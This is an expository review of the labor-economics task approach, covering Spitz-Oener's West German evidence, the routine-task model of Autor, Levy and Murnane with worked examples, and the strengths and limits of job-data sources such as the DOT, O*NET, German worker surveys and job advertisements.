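# Measuring technical change by job tasks: Spitz-Oener's evidence and the task-content literature

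## The question and the routine-task model

Labor economists use the task approach to study how technology changes work. They break jobs down into activities, such as calculating, advising a customer or running a machine, and measure how the mix shifts over time. They then try to connect those shifts to a technology, usually the computer, and to changes in whom employers hire and what they pay. A central case is West Germany, where Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, used survey data to follow the content of the same occupations from 1979 to 1999.

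The method grew out of a puzzle about educated workers. When the supply of something grows and nothing else changes, its price normally falls. The supply of educated workers grew a great deal in the last decades of the twentieth century, yet their relative pay did not fall. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, note that the relative earnings of US college graduates rose rapidly after 1980. Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg (2009), in *Revisiting the German Wage Structure*, found that the share of West German workers with a college degree rose from 4.7 percent in 1975 to 14.8 percent in 2004, while graduates' pay showed no clear trend relative to the pay of workers with an apprenticeship.

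Many economists read such facts as evidence of skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. This reading had some support, because industries, firms and plants that adopted computers also tended to employ more college graduates. Critics replied that the phrase only names the pattern, and Autor and colleagues agree that the usual interpretation "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause." It leaves unclear what computers do in an office that makes graduates more useful and clerks less so. Without a mechanism, the theory fits almost any rise in demand for graduates and gives no reason to expect one occupation to change more than another.

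### Why schooling and pay are poor measures of work

Economists had mostly studied this question with data on schooling and wages, because nearly every labor survey collects both. But a worker's schooling does not show what an employer asks that worker to do, and two people with the same degree can do very different work. This omission matters a great deal if technology is changing what workers with a given education do.

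Wages are closer to the job, but they depend on employers' demand for a kind of work, the number of people who can do it, and the rules for setting pay. Those rules were strong in West Germany, where Dustmann and colleagues report that union agreements covered 87.3 percent of workers in 1995. A German firm typically recognizes a union by joining an employer federation, which then negotiates wages with the union for a whole industry and region, usually every year. If an agreement holds pay differences in place, a rise in demand for complex work may change hiring and the content of jobs long before it changes wages.

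Dustmann and colleagues showed that between 1975 and 1989 the real wage at the 85th percentile of the West German male distribution rose by 27.2 percent, against about 16 percent at the median. This made partly wrong the long-held belief of many scholars that the West German wage distribution had barely moved in the 1980s. Some had cited that belief as evidence against the technology explanation, since German firms could buy the same computers as American ones. Even with the new figures, it would have been hard to tell from wages alone whether the cause was a change in work, in bargaining or in the supply of graduates. Spitz-Oener therefore subtitled her article "Looking outside the Wage Structure", the wage structure being the pattern of pay differences between and within groups of workers.

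The over-education view is a rival account of rising education in which technology plays little part. According to this view, universities produced graduates faster than the economy created graduate jobs, so overqualified people filled jobs that had changed little. The worry goes back at least to the 1940s and spread as college enrollment climbed in the 1960s. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2011), in *Overeducation and Mismatch in the Labor Market*, trace the economic literature to reports that the surge of American graduates in the early 1970s had lowered the returns to a college education.

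Most of that literature relies on a wage equation introduced by Greg Duncan and Saul Hoffman. It splits a worker's education into the years the job requires, any years beyond that, and any years short of it. Someone with 16 years of schooling in a job that requires 12 has four years of overschooling, and the equation estimates how those four years affect pay. Leuven and Oosterbeek judge it "at best loosely related" to the question that started the field. The equation takes the job's requirement as given, whereas the dispute is about whether requirements rose. Counts of overeducated workers have a similar weakness. Estimates commonly run from a fifth to a half of all workers, but the argument depends on the trend, which is poorly established.

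Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by comparing the work done in the same occupation at different times. If over-education is the whole explanation, a bookkeeper in 1999 has more education than one in 1979 but does roughly the same work. If technology raised the requirements of the job, the work itself is different. Both accounts can be partly true. Spitz-Oener attributes about 36 percent of the educational upgrading in West German employment to changes in what occupations involve, so other causes may account for the rest.

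### Tasks, skills and occupations

To make the comparison, economists need to distinguish workers' skills from the tasks they do. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the standard definitions. A task is a unit of work, such as adding up an invoice, that yields some output. A skill is a capability that lets a worker perform tasks. Workers apply skills to tasks in return for wages, and the match between skills and tasks can change even when the worker and the job title stay the same. For example, check-in machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats from airline gate agents, while computers let the agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly. An agent who worked through the change may have had the same schooling and title throughout but done different tasks afterward.

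In the routine-task model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Ordinary job classifications group occupations by the service they provide, which obscures many of the tasks they share. For example, office clerks and assembly-line machine operators are classified far apart, though both do a lot of work that follows set procedures. So are truck drivers and food service workers, though both must constantly adjust to what they see around them.

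The model's most important distinction is between routine and nonroutine tasks. A routine task is one that a machine can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules, such as checking how hot the steel is in a finishing mill or positioning windshields on cars in a factory. A nonroutine task is one whose rules people do not understand well enough to write down as instructions. Autor and colleagues borrow the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled check without being able to state the rules they use. Both tasks therefore counted as nonroutine in 2003, though the boundary moves as machines improve.

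A task can therefore be dull or repetitive without being "routine". Mopping floors is repetitive for a janitor, but a machine that mops needs to recognize objects and find its way around a room whose layout changes. Autor stresses that this difficulty is a fact about computer technology and tells us little about how the job feels to the worker.

Most of the literature uses five task categories. They come from dividing both mental and physical work into routine and nonroutine tasks, then splitting nonroutine mental work into analytic and interactive tasks. The examples and expected effects below come from Autor and colleagues, who list the analytic and interactive examples together.

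| Task category | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis | Strong complement to workers |
| Nonroutine interactive | Persuading, selling, managing others | Strong complement to workers |
| Routine cognitive | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive customer service | Substantial substitution for workers |
| Routine manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly | Substantial substitution for workers |
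| Nonroutine manual | Janitorial work, truck driving | Little of either |

A computer can take over part of a job without copying everything the worker does. Cash machines took over many of bank tellers' functions without checking signatures or making conversation. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings until a task that seemed to need judgment no longer does, for example by presenting every part to a factory robot in the same position. The categories describe tasks as people carry them out under given conditions, and both the technology and the conditions can change.

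### The Autor, Levy and Murnane model

Mechanizing repetitive physical work was already an old story when computers arrived. What the computer added was the ability to store, retrieve and act on information. Earlier office technology had increased the demand for clerks, because somebody had to handle all the extra paper. Computers also increased the amount of information processing, but they could do the processing themselves. With the price of computing power falling more than a trillion-fold, this became a cheap substitute for a good deal of human work. Autor and colleagues turn the argument into a small economic model with three assumptions:

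1. Computers substitute for people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine tasks.
2. Routine and nonroutine tasks are imperfect substitutes for each other. A firm cannot simply replace its managers with more calculation.
3. More routine input makes nonroutine work more productive. A lawyer with a thorough bibliographic search in hand does better legal research, and a manager with timely market data makes better decisions.

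They then write the economy's output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Here L_R is routine work done by people, C is computer capital, and L_N is nonroutine work, each measured in units of effective input. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of nonroutine work in production. Because L_R and C are added inside the bracket, a unit of computing is a perfect substitute for a unit of human routine work. The first assumption requires only that computers replace routine work more easily than nonroutine work, but assuming perfect substitution keeps the algebra short.

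The wage for routine work follows at once. No firm will pay a person more for a unit of routine work than the same unit costs from a computer. If a unit of computer capital costs p, the routine wage per unit is also p, and it falls in step with the computer price. (In earlier decades computers were so expensive that people did routine work for less than p, and the link did not yet bind.)

Next comes the wage for nonroutine work. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it. Write R for the ratio of total routine input to nonroutine input, (L_R + C)/L_N. The formula for output then gives a routine wage of (1−b) × R^(−b) and a nonroutine wage of b × R^(1−b). Setting the routine wage equal to p yields

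R = ((1−b)/p)^(1/b)

and the ratio of nonroutine to routine pay is R × b/(1−b). A cheaper computer raises R, and a higher R raises the relative reward for nonroutine work.

If b is 0.5 and the computer price is 0.5, then R equals 1, both kinds of work pay 0.5 per unit, and the pay ratio is 1. Halving the computer price to 0.25 raises R to 4, lowers the routine wage to 0.25, and raises the nonroutine wage to 1, so the pay ratio rises to 4. Halving the computer price always multiplies the pay ratio by 2^(1/b), which is 4 when b is 0.5 and about 2.4 when b is 0.8.

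Workers respond by choosing the task that earns them more. Their choice depends on comparative advantage, which is how good a person is at one task relative to the other. The same principle governs the choice between people and machines. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in its Japanese car plants but sparingly in India because Indian labor was much cheaper, even though the robots could do the same things in both countries.

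A made-up economy of 100 people illustrates how workers sort into tasks. Sixty are analysts, who can each produce 1 unit of nonroutine work or half a unit of routine work. Twenty are switchers, who can each produce 1 unit of routine work or half a unit of nonroutine work. The other 20 are stayers, who can each produce 1 unit of routine work or only 0.2 of a unit of nonroutine work.

| | Computer price 0.50 | Computer price 0.25 |
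|---|---|---|
| Pay per unit, routine work | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pay per unit, nonroutine work | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| People in routine tasks | 40 | 20 |
| People in nonroutine tasks | 60 | 80 |
| Routine units from people | 40 | 20 |
| Routine units from computers | 20 | 260 |
| Nonroutine units | 60 | 70 |
| Total output | 60 | 140 |

At the higher computer price, the switchers do routine work because they earn 0.50 in it and would earn only 0.25 in nonroutine work. After the price falls, they would earn 0.25 in routine work and 0.50 in nonroutine work, so they move to nonroutine work and their pay is unchanged. The analysts' pay doubles from 0.50 to 1. The stayers can now earn 0.25 in routine work or 0.20 in nonroutine work, so they remain in routine work and their pay halves.

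In the example, the economy uses 280 units of routine input after the price falls, up from 60, while people do half as much routine work as before. Data on jobs would show only the decline in human work, not the expansion of routine processing. Pay data can also mislead, since they mix the price of a task with the abilities of the people doing it. Average pay in nonroutine tasks is 0.875 after the change because the switchers who moved in are less productive there than the analysts. A survey would therefore show average pay in nonroutine jobs at 3.5 times that in routine jobs, although the true ratio per unit of work is 4.

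The model's equations don't include education. Autor and colleagues add it through a separate claim, that highly educated workers have a comparative advantage in nonroutine tasks. The claim is plausible, but if it were false, computers could still move people from routine to nonroutine work without raising the demand for graduates.

### Predictions for industries and occupations

So far the only cause of change in the model is the price of computers, which is the same for everyone. A researcher would therefore have only a single national time series, in which many other things changed too. To get testable predictions, Autor and colleagues let industries differ in b. An industry with a low b, such as one that mainly processes standard forms, relies heavily on routine input, so the same fall in the computer price should affect it more.

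Suppose b is 0.3 in one industry and 0.7 in another, and a 1 percent cut in the price of either product raises its sales by 2 percent. The computer price falls by 1 percent while nonroutine wages stay fixed. Routine input makes up 70 percent of costs in the first industry, so its costs and price fall by about 0.7 percent. Sales volume then rises by about 1.4 percent and revenue by about 0.7 percent. With this kind of production function, firms spend a constant share of revenue on each input. The first industry therefore buys about 0.7 percent more nonroutine work and, because routine input is also 1 percent cheaper, about 1.7 percent more routine input. In the second industry, nonroutine work rises by about 0.3 percent and routine input by about 1.3 percent.

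People are leaving routine tasks at the same time, so computers must supply the additional routine input. The model then yields three predictions:

1. Industries that relied most on routine tasks before computers should adopt computers most heavily as the price falls. Nobody can observe b directly, but an industry's routine share in the pre-computer period is a reasonable stand-in.
2. Industries that invest more in computers should show a larger fall in human routine work and a larger rise in nonroutine work.
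3. Occupations that invest more in computers should show the same pattern in the tasks their members perform.

The industry predictions assume that customers respond strongly to lower prices. The model makes this assumption for every product, and it is why revenue rose in the arithmetic above. If a 1 percent price cut had raised sales by only half a percent, revenue would have fallen, and the industry would have bought less nonroutine work. An industry could therefore computerize quickly without hiring more analysts or managers, and this would not be evidence against the idea that computers replace routine work.

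The prediction about occupations is less well grounded. An occupation does not sell a product or choose its own equipment, so Autor and colleagues extend the result to occupations by analogy. This prediction still bears most directly on the dispute with the over-education view, because it concerns changes within jobs that keep the same name. Testing it requires data on an occupation's tasks at more than one date.

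### What the model leaves open

Autor and colleagues leave nonroutine manual work out of their formal model, which covers only the other four task categories, because computers seemed neither to replace janitors and truck drivers nor to make them much more productive. The omission is substantial because many low-paid jobs consist largely of such work, and a two-task model offers little basis for predicting whether those jobs should grow or shrink. The model also concentrates on how given jobs are done, but firms also reorganized themselves around computers and introduced new products, and both changes may have affected the demand for skills.

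The model also allows workers to differ in ability but does not divide them into high-, medium- and low-skill groups, so it cannot easily describe a case in which the middle group loses ground to both of the others. Acemoglu and Autor (2011) built a more general framework to address this, which Autor summarizes. They rank all tasks in the economy from least to most complex on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the three skill groups can perform any task, but the advantage of higher-skilled workers grows with complexity. In equilibrium, low-skilled workers perform the least complex tasks, medium-skilled workers those in the middle and high-skilled workers the most complex. At each boundary, the two neighboring groups would perform the task at equal cost.

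In this framework, machines compete with workers for tasks. Autor expects machines to take over routine tasks first, and medium-skilled workers perform most of those. Suppose medium-skilled workers begin with the tasks from 0.3 to 0.7 and machines take over those from 0.45 to 0.55. The displaced workers compete for tasks on either side, and the group's boundaries might move out to 0.28 and 0.73. In the simplest version of the framework, each task receives an equal share of total spending, so the medium-skilled group's share of income falls from 40 percent to 35 percent. Output rises because machines do some tasks more cheaply, but the group's pay rises only if output grows by more than about 14 percent, and falls if output grows by less.

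In the earlier model, the wage for routine work had to fall one for one with the price of computers. In the later framework, how displaced workers fare depends on how productive they are in the tasks they move to and how much automation lowers the price of everything else. The framework also allows employment to shift toward both ends of the skill range. Economists call this job polarization when high-paid and low-paid occupations grow and those in the middle shrink. Because the framework allows medium-skilled pay to rise or fall, observing either one does little to test the theory unless the researcher also measures the tasks.

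### From job data to a claim about technology

An ideal test would compare two identical economies, closed to each other and to the rest of the world, where computer prices fell sharply in only one. Because nobody can run this test, researchers work through a sequence of steps, and a claim about technology is only as reliable as the weakest step.

Researchers first choose a source that describes jobs, either an official database of occupations or a survey that asks workers what they do. They use the descriptions to construct task scores, which measure how much a worker or an occupation performs each category of task. They then compare the scores over time, separating within-occupation change, which happens when people in the same occupation do different things, from between-occupation change, which happens when employment moves from some occupations to others. Next, they ask whether tasks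 changed most where computers spread fastest, and whether something else could explain the pattern, such as a better-educated workforce or the growing number of women in paid work. Only then can they estimate what the task changes imply for education, employment and wages.

A data source that describes each occupation only once cannot show change within occupations, because every bookkeeper from 1979 to 1999 receives the same task scores. Autor expects tasks to shift in the same direction within occupations as between them. If he is right, a study based on such a source will understate how much work has changed.

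## Choosing a source of job data

Economists describe jobs using expert ratings of occupations, workers' own reports, or the text of job advertisements. The best-known expert ratings are in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), which the US Department of Labor first published in 1939, and its online successor, O*NET. Worker surveys include Germany's Qualification and Career Survey, which Spitz-Oener used, and the British skills surveys. Handel (2008) introduced a smaller American survey, STAMP (Skills, Technology, and Management Practices), in *Measuring Job Content*.

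| Source | Who supplies the information | Form of the answers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | Government job analysts | Numbered scales, one set of ratings per job title | Editions in 1939, 1949, 1965 and 1977, partial revision in 1991 |
| O*NET | Sampled workers, occupational experts and job analysts | Mostly scales of importance and level, averaged by occupation | First complete version in 2008, updated in batches since |
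| Qualification and Career Survey | Some 20,000 to 30,000 German workers per wave | A list of tasks, yes or no until 1991/92 | 1979, 1985/86, 1991/92, 1998/99 and later waves |
| British skills surveys | About 4,000 to 5,000 workers per wave | Importance of each activity to the job | 1997, 2001, 2006 and 2012, with forerunners in 1986 and 1992 |
| STAMP | 2,304 US workers | Mostly concrete questions about what the worker does | October 2004 to January 2006 |
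| Job advertisements | Employers | Free text | Continuous |

### Expert ratings of occupations

The Department of Labor created the DOT during the Depression to help its employment offices match job-seekers to vacancies. Analysts watched people at their workplaces, interviewed them and rated their jobs. The 1977 edition has more than 12,000 job titles, each with scores for characteristics such as the schooling required and how complex the work with data, people and things is. Because the analysts are trained and follow the same written instructions, the ratings don't depend on how highly workers think of their own jobs.

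The numbers are hard to interpret, however. The scale for dealing with people runs from 0 for mentoring, the most complex activity, to 8 for taking instructions, the least complex. Diverting (amusing) people ranks as more complex than persuading them. Handel doubts that the levels on such scales form a clear order.

The choice of workplaces also favored manufacturing. Cain, in *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, part of a National Research Council review from 1980, examined records from about 1,950 of the workplaces behind the 1977 edition. Manufacturing accounted for 67 percent of them, but only 8 percent of US workplaces and 32 percent of employment. Retail trade accounted for 4 percent, compared with 29 percent of workplaces nationally. Greater variety among factory jobs could have justified the imbalance, but Cain found no evidence either way. The analysts also treated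 clerical work as a single industry, which assumes that office jobs differ little from one kind of business to another. This assumption is a problem for research on computers because much routine cognitive work takes place in offices.

Many job titles were defined from very little observation. Cain found that 64 percent of a sample of 307 titles relied on an unverified definition from the previous edition or on new analysis of only one or two jobs. One or two visits may be enough if everyone with the title does nearly the same work, but the analysts usually had no way to tell whether they did.

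For a study of change, the age of the ratings matters more. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann (2013), in *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany*, cite the sociologist Kenneth Spenner's finding that around two thirds of the ratings in the fourth edition (1977) came from earlier editions. Suppose the true score for analytic work rose from 40 to 52 in every occupation between two editions, but analysts re-rated only a third of the occupations. The average score would rise from 40 to 44, and two thirds of occupations would appear not to have changed. The understatement would be smaller if some occupations had changed more than others and analysts had concentrated on those.

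Even a new visit could miss a change. For two thirds of the job records that Cain examined, analysts had only to note departures from the previous edition's description, and some records gave no description beyond "same as third edition." She suspected that this practice led analysts to see more similarity than there was. In 1981 she and Donald Treiman concluded that researchers could not legitimately use the DOT to study how job content changed over time. But copied ratings tend to hide change rather than create a false appearance of it, so a shift between editions may well understate the true one.

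O*NET replaced most of the analysts' visits with questionnaires. Its early versions recoded old DOT information, and in 2001 it began to survey random samples of workers through their employers. Each worker answers only some of the questions, and O*NET publishes averages for each occupation, not individual answers. Analysts still rate abilities and skills, but they now work from written descriptions. O*NET issued a new round of their ratings in December 2025.

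Many O*NET questions ask for a level from 1 to 7 and give examples at three points. Handel describes a question about estimating quantities. Its example for level 2 was judging the size of household furnishings to be crated, for level 4 estimating the time needed to evacuate a city, and for level 6 estimating the amount of natural resources beneath the world's oceans. A police officer would struggle to place police work on this scale. The extreme examples also discourage high answers. In the first complete database, fewer than one in a thousand occupational ratings was 6.5 or above. Still, the scores contain useful information, and about 40 percent of the items had correlations with wages above 0.3.

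According to O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2021), the program has since enlarged its samples of employers to offset falling response rates and rewritten many of the examples to make them clearer. Scores from before the rewriting may not be comparable with later ones.

O*NET does not update every occupation at once. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release had new information from workers and experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such information. Some occupations have gone much longer without an update than others. At an earlier release, O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page counted 881 occupations with at least one such update and 771 with more than one, so 110 had only one. A researcher who compares two releases therefore compares a mixture of new and old descriptions. The method can also change. In December 2025, O*NET introduced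 ratings of work styles produced jointly by artificial intelligence and experts.

### Workers' own reports

Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training and the research institute of the federal labor office started the Qualification and Career Survey together. Each of the first four waves interviewed roughly one in every thousand members of the workforce. The survey draws a new sample each time, but the waves share a set of occupation codes, so Spitz-Oener could compare bookkeepers in 1979 with different bookkeepers in 1998/99.

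The population surveyed did change between waves. The 1979 wave excluded foreign workers, while the 1991/92 wave included some who spoke German and, after reunification, East Germans. Spitz-Oener kept only West German residents of German nationality so that changes in who was surveyed would not be mistaken for changes in work. Her results therefore exclude foreign workers, many of whom had factory jobs. The samples remain large after such restrictions. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann, who select West German workers aged 15 to 65 working at least ten hours a week, have between 22,900 and 28,088 people in each of the four waves.

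Sample size matters because the researcher has to divide the sample among occupations. With 25,000 workers spread evenly over 100 occupations, each occupation has 250. If half of them report a task, the margin of error on that share is about 6 percentage points either way. A survey of 2,304 people would have only about 23 in each occupation and a margin of about 20 points. The smaller survey could describe the whole workforce quite well but could hardly track a single occupation, such as bookkeeping, over time.

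The German survey gave workers a list of tasks and asked which ones were part of their job. The list and its wording changed between waves, and the 1998/99 wave also asked how often people did each task, but no wave recorded the time spent on each one. A clerk in 1979 might have spent 90 percent of the week on bookkeeping and 10 percent advising customers, while the clerk's successor in 1999 might have spent 40 percent on bookkeeping and 60 percent on advice. Both would mark both tasks, so yes-or-no answers would show no change. Such answers can also overstate a change, because a clerk who starts giving advice for ten minutes a week adds the same task as one who starts giving it for half the week.

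The task list also predates the routine-task model by decades. It grew out of questions in a 1969 German household survey, when officials wanted better descriptions of occupations for the employment service. The designers are therefore unlikely to have chosen items to confirm a theory about computers. But the list has no item on whether a worker follows explicit rules, so researchers must decide which tasks are routine.

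Respondents to the British surveys rate how important each activity is to their job. These ratings are more informative than yes-or-no answers, but people may differ in what they mean by "important." Handel makes a similar criticism of an American survey from the 1970s, in which workers agreed or disagreed with the statement "My job requires a high level of skill." They had to decide what counted as skill, and they probably compared their job with others close to it rather than with all jobs.

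His remedy, which he calls explicit scaling, is to ask about concrete facts and behavior. STAMP asks, for example, whether a worker adds and subtracts, uses fractions, uses algebra or uses calculus as a regular part of the job. About 91 percent of respondents gave answers that fit a single order of difficulty, so that those who did a harder kind of math also did the easier kinds. The resulting math score correlated more strongly with the education the job required (0.42) than with the worker's own education (0.32), which is some evidence that people were describing their jobs and not just themselves.

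Explicit scaling doesn't work for everything. A food server's workload might be the number of customers per hour and a teacher's the class size, which have no common unit. STAMP also came too late to show how computers changed work in the 1980s and 1990s.

All these surveys depend on people reporting their work accurately. Some may exaggerate its difficulty, and nobody visits to check. Such exaggeration distorts a study of change less than a study of levels. If workers overstate their analytic tasks by five points in every wave, subtracting one wave from another removes the error. Subtraction doesn't remove errors caused by people coming to understand a question differently, and Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann found signs that some German items had changed their meaning over time.

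### The text of job advertisements

Employers write job advertisements in their own words, not as answers to a questionnaire, and researchers count the words or phrases that indicate a task, such as "analyze" or "bookkeeping." The usual measure is the share of advertisements that mention the task, or the number of mentions per thousand words. Advertisements appear every day, and old newspapers extend the record back before the worker surveys began. Two employers can also describe the same occupation differently. New tools show up quickly in advertisements. O*NET uses online postings to identify the software that employers want, and in May 2026 it listed 176 "hot technologies" on that basis.

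The weakness of advertisements is that they show what an employer asks for, which may not be what the new employee does. Cain saw the same problem in the orders that employers phoned in to US employment offices, which supplied a little of the evidence for the DOT. She thought the orders probably reflected hiring requirements more than the work itself and might overstate the skills involved. Employers may also leave out whatever seems obvious. An employer advertising for a bookkeeper has little reason to mention adding up figures, and one advertising an office job may stop mentioning word processing once every applicant can do it.

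Advertisements also describe only vacancies. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and employers advertise 100 posts in a year. If the share of advertisements that require data analysis rises from zero to 50 percent, the share of all jobs in the occupation that require it might rise by only 5 percentage points, because only 50 jobs need have changed. Employers place more advertisements per worker in occupations with high turnover, and they place none for jobs they fill by word of mouth.

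### What a single score per occupation leaves out

The DOT and O*NET give everyone in an occupation the same score, which hides differences between workers in the same occupation. Suppose two clerks have true scores for analytic work of 20 and 60, and two salespeople have scores of 40 and 80. The occupational averages are 40 and 60. The variance of the individual scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean of 50, is 500. Replacing each person's score with the occupational average reduces the variance to 100, which removes four fifths of it.

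In *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation*, Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019) used international surveys to construct task scores for individual workers. In the United States, differences between workers in the same detailed occupation made up 65 percent of the variance in nonroutine analytic work and 83 percent in manual work. Some of this variation must be noise, since the scores come from a handful of questions and respondents make mistakes. But it can't all be noise, because Autor and Handel found that tasks within an occupation vary systematically with workers' education, sex and race.

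Germany's Federal Employment Agency runs an online database, BERUFENET, in which experts list the requirements of each occupation. Expert scores from 2011 to 2013 can be compared with the answers of 27,777 workers in the 2012 and 2018 rounds of the German survey. The two sources are fairly consistent on which occupations involve the most analytic and interactive work, but those occupations look more specialized in the expert data. In the ten that rank highest, such work makes up 98 to 100 percent of the job according to the experts and 65 to 81 percent according to the workers.

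The difference affects estimates of pay. In occupations where the expert score for analytic and interactive work is 10 percentage points higher, and the score for nonroutine manual work is correspondingly lower, wages are about 4.6 percent higher after adjusting for education, experience in the job and other characteristics. Workers' own scores are only about 3.6 points higher in these occupations. When the calculation includes both scores, wages are about 3.7 percent higher for each 10 points on a worker's own score and about 3.2 percent higher for each 10 points on the expert score. The workers' own tasks therefore account for about 1.3 percentage points (3.6 × 0.37) of the original 4.6, or 28 percent of the apparent effect of the occupation. This share ranges from 26 to 34 percent under other assumptions and is highest when the occupational groups are broad.

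This is an error only if the researcher wants to separate the effect of being in an occupation from the effect of what the individual does there. The 4.6 percent figure is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know how much better the more analytic occupations pay. Expert scores also explained wages about as well as workers' reports did in most of the comparisons.

### The same occupation in different countries

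Few countries have anything like O*NET, so researchers often apply the American scores elsewhere. This assumes that a sales worker in Ghana does the same tasks as one in the United States. Lewandowski and colleagues tested the assumption with worker surveys from 47 countries. They chose survey questions that matched O*NET well in the United States, then used the same questions everywhere. Their main measure was routine task intensity, a score for how much routine work outweighs other work.

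Managers, professionals and technicians did more routine work in poorer countries than in richer ones. Middle- and low-skilled occupations showed no such steady pattern. The researchers also ranked occupations by routine task intensity within each country and compared the ranking with O*NET's. The correlation was 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries and 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest.

American scores can be badly wrong, in large part because of street sellers. They are common in countries such as Bolivia and Ghana, and O*NET gives their occupations high scores for dealing with people. The American scores therefore imply that middle-skilled work in some poor countries is less routine than managerial and professional work there, but the local surveys show that it is quite routine.

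Most of the discrepancy between O*NET and the surveys comes from real differences between countries or from how people in each country answer, not from the two sources measuring different things. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this by applying average scores from the American worker survey to every country. The results looked much more like O*NET's than like those from local answers. But the surveys in the poorer countries covered mainly cities, and the surveys used a single question to measure all manual work.

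### Matching the source to the question

Fixed expert scores are often good enough for studying employment shifts between occupations in a rich country. If clerks score 60 for routine work and managers score 20, and a tenth of the workforce moves from clerical work to management, the average score falls by 4 points. This calculation requires only one sound description of each occupation and a count of its workers. O*NET also distinguishes about 900 occupations, a finer breakdown than most worker surveys can support.

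The German survey is the strongest source on changes within occupations in the 1980s and 1990s, because it is large and began before personal computers spread through offices. It shows which tasks entered or left a job better than it shows how the working day changed. The British surveys can serve as a check, though their smaller samples require broader occupational groups.

Studying differences in pay between people with the same job title requires data from individual workers, and a study of a poor country should use a local survey if there is one. Questions like Handel's are the most useful for deciding what schools should teach, since "uses algebra at work" has a plain meaning that a score of 4 does not. Job advertisements are best for detecting the first demand for a new program or technique, but only a later survey of workers can show how many people came to use it.

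## Turning job data into task scores

None of these surveys and databases includes the five task categories, so researchers construct the task scores themselves. They decide which survey items or expert ratings belong in each category, then combine them into a number. Both steps involve judgment, and depending on the choices, an office clerk's job can rank as the most routine in the economy or as fairly average.

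### Spitz-Oener's index

Spitz-Oener narrows the usual definition of a routine task by requiring that a computer can do it at a reasonable cost. She sorted the activities on the German survey's list as follows.

| Task category | Activities |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Researching, analyzing, evaluating and planning; making plans, designing and sketching; working out rules; using and interpreting rules |
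| Nonroutine interactive | Negotiating, coordinating and organizing; teaching or training; selling, buying, advising customers and advertising; entertaining or presenting; employing or managing personnel |
| Routine cognitive | Calculating; bookkeeping; correcting texts or data; measuring length, weight or temperature |
| Routine manual | Operating or controlling machines; equipping machines |
| Nonroutine manual | Repairing or renovating buildings, machines or vehicles; restoring art or monuments; serving or accommodating |

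"Using and interpreting rules" counts as nonroutine, and deciding how a regulation applies to an unusual case does take judgment. But the same survey item also covers simply following the regulation, which is characteristic of routine tasks.

A worker's score in a category is

score = 100 × (activities in the category that the worker performs) / (all activities listed in the category)

For example, an office worker might calculate, correct texts and advise customers. If each entry between semicolons in the table counts as one activity, this worker performs two of the four routine cognitive activities, for a score of 50, and one of the five interactive activities, for a score of 20. The other three scores are 0.

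Another possible index divides the number of tasks in each category by the worker's total number of tasks. Two of this worker's three tasks are routine cognitive and one is interactive, so the shares are 67 percent and 33 percent. Suppose the worker takes on some planning, a nonroutine analytic activity, and keeps the other three tasks.

| Task category | Spitz-Oener's index, before | Spitz-Oener's index, after | Share of all tasks, before | Share of all tasks, after |
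|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 50 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Nonroutine interactive | 20 | 20 | 33 | 25 |
| Nonroutine analytic | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Spitz-Oener's index shows no change in routine cognitive work, while the share index shows a fall of 17 points, even though the worker still calculates and corrects texts. The share index describes the change better if planning has taken time from the older tasks, and Spitz-Oener's does if the working day has become fuller. We can't tell which happened from yes-or-no answers. The share index is less distorted if people in later waves tick more boxes for reasons unrelated to their work, because the extra ticks raise all of Spitz-Oener's scores but may barely change the shares.

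An occupation's score is the average of its workers' scores. With Spitz-Oener's index, this equals the average of the percentages of workers who perform each activity. If 80 percent of the people in an occupation calculate, 60 percent keep books, 40 percent correct texts and 20 percent take measurements, the occupation scores 50 for routine cognitive work. A reader can therefore trace a change in the score to particular answers.

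Scores in different categories are not comparable. One activity adds 50 points in the routine manual category, which has two activities, but only 20 in the interactive category, which has five. Someone who operates a machine and advises customers therefore scores higher for the machine work, even if advising fills most of the day. Scores also depend on how activities are grouped. If calculating and bookkeeping counted as a single activity, the office worker would perform two of three routine cognitive activities and score 67 instead of 50.

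### Five ratings from the DOT

Autor and colleagues used the DOT analysts' ratings of each occupation on 44 characteristics, rather than a list of tasks. To choose one rating for each category, they read the definitions, looked at how occupations scored and studied the examples in the analysts' handbook.

| Task category | DOT rating | Examples from the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematics required | From adding two-digit numbers to analyzing the aerodynamics of aircraft |
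| Nonroutine interactive | Direction, control and planning of activities | Prosecuting a court case, commanding a fishing crew |
| Routine cognitive | Set limits, tolerances or standards | Operating a billing machine, checking the dimensions of bottles |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Packing farm produce, attaching hands to watch faces |
| Nonroutine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | Driving a bus, pruning trees |

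The ratings rank occupations but have no natural unit, so a step from level 2 to level 3 in mathematics may be larger or smaller than a step from 3 to 4. Autor and colleagues therefore converted each rating to a percentile of the 1960 distribution, choosing 1960 because few workplaces had computers then. They gave workers in the 1960 census the 1977 ratings for their occupations, averaged these within 1,120 groups defined by industry, sex and education, and ranked the groups. A group with a score of 70 ranked above about 70 percent of 1960 employment. They gave groups in later years the percentile that their rating would have had in 1960.

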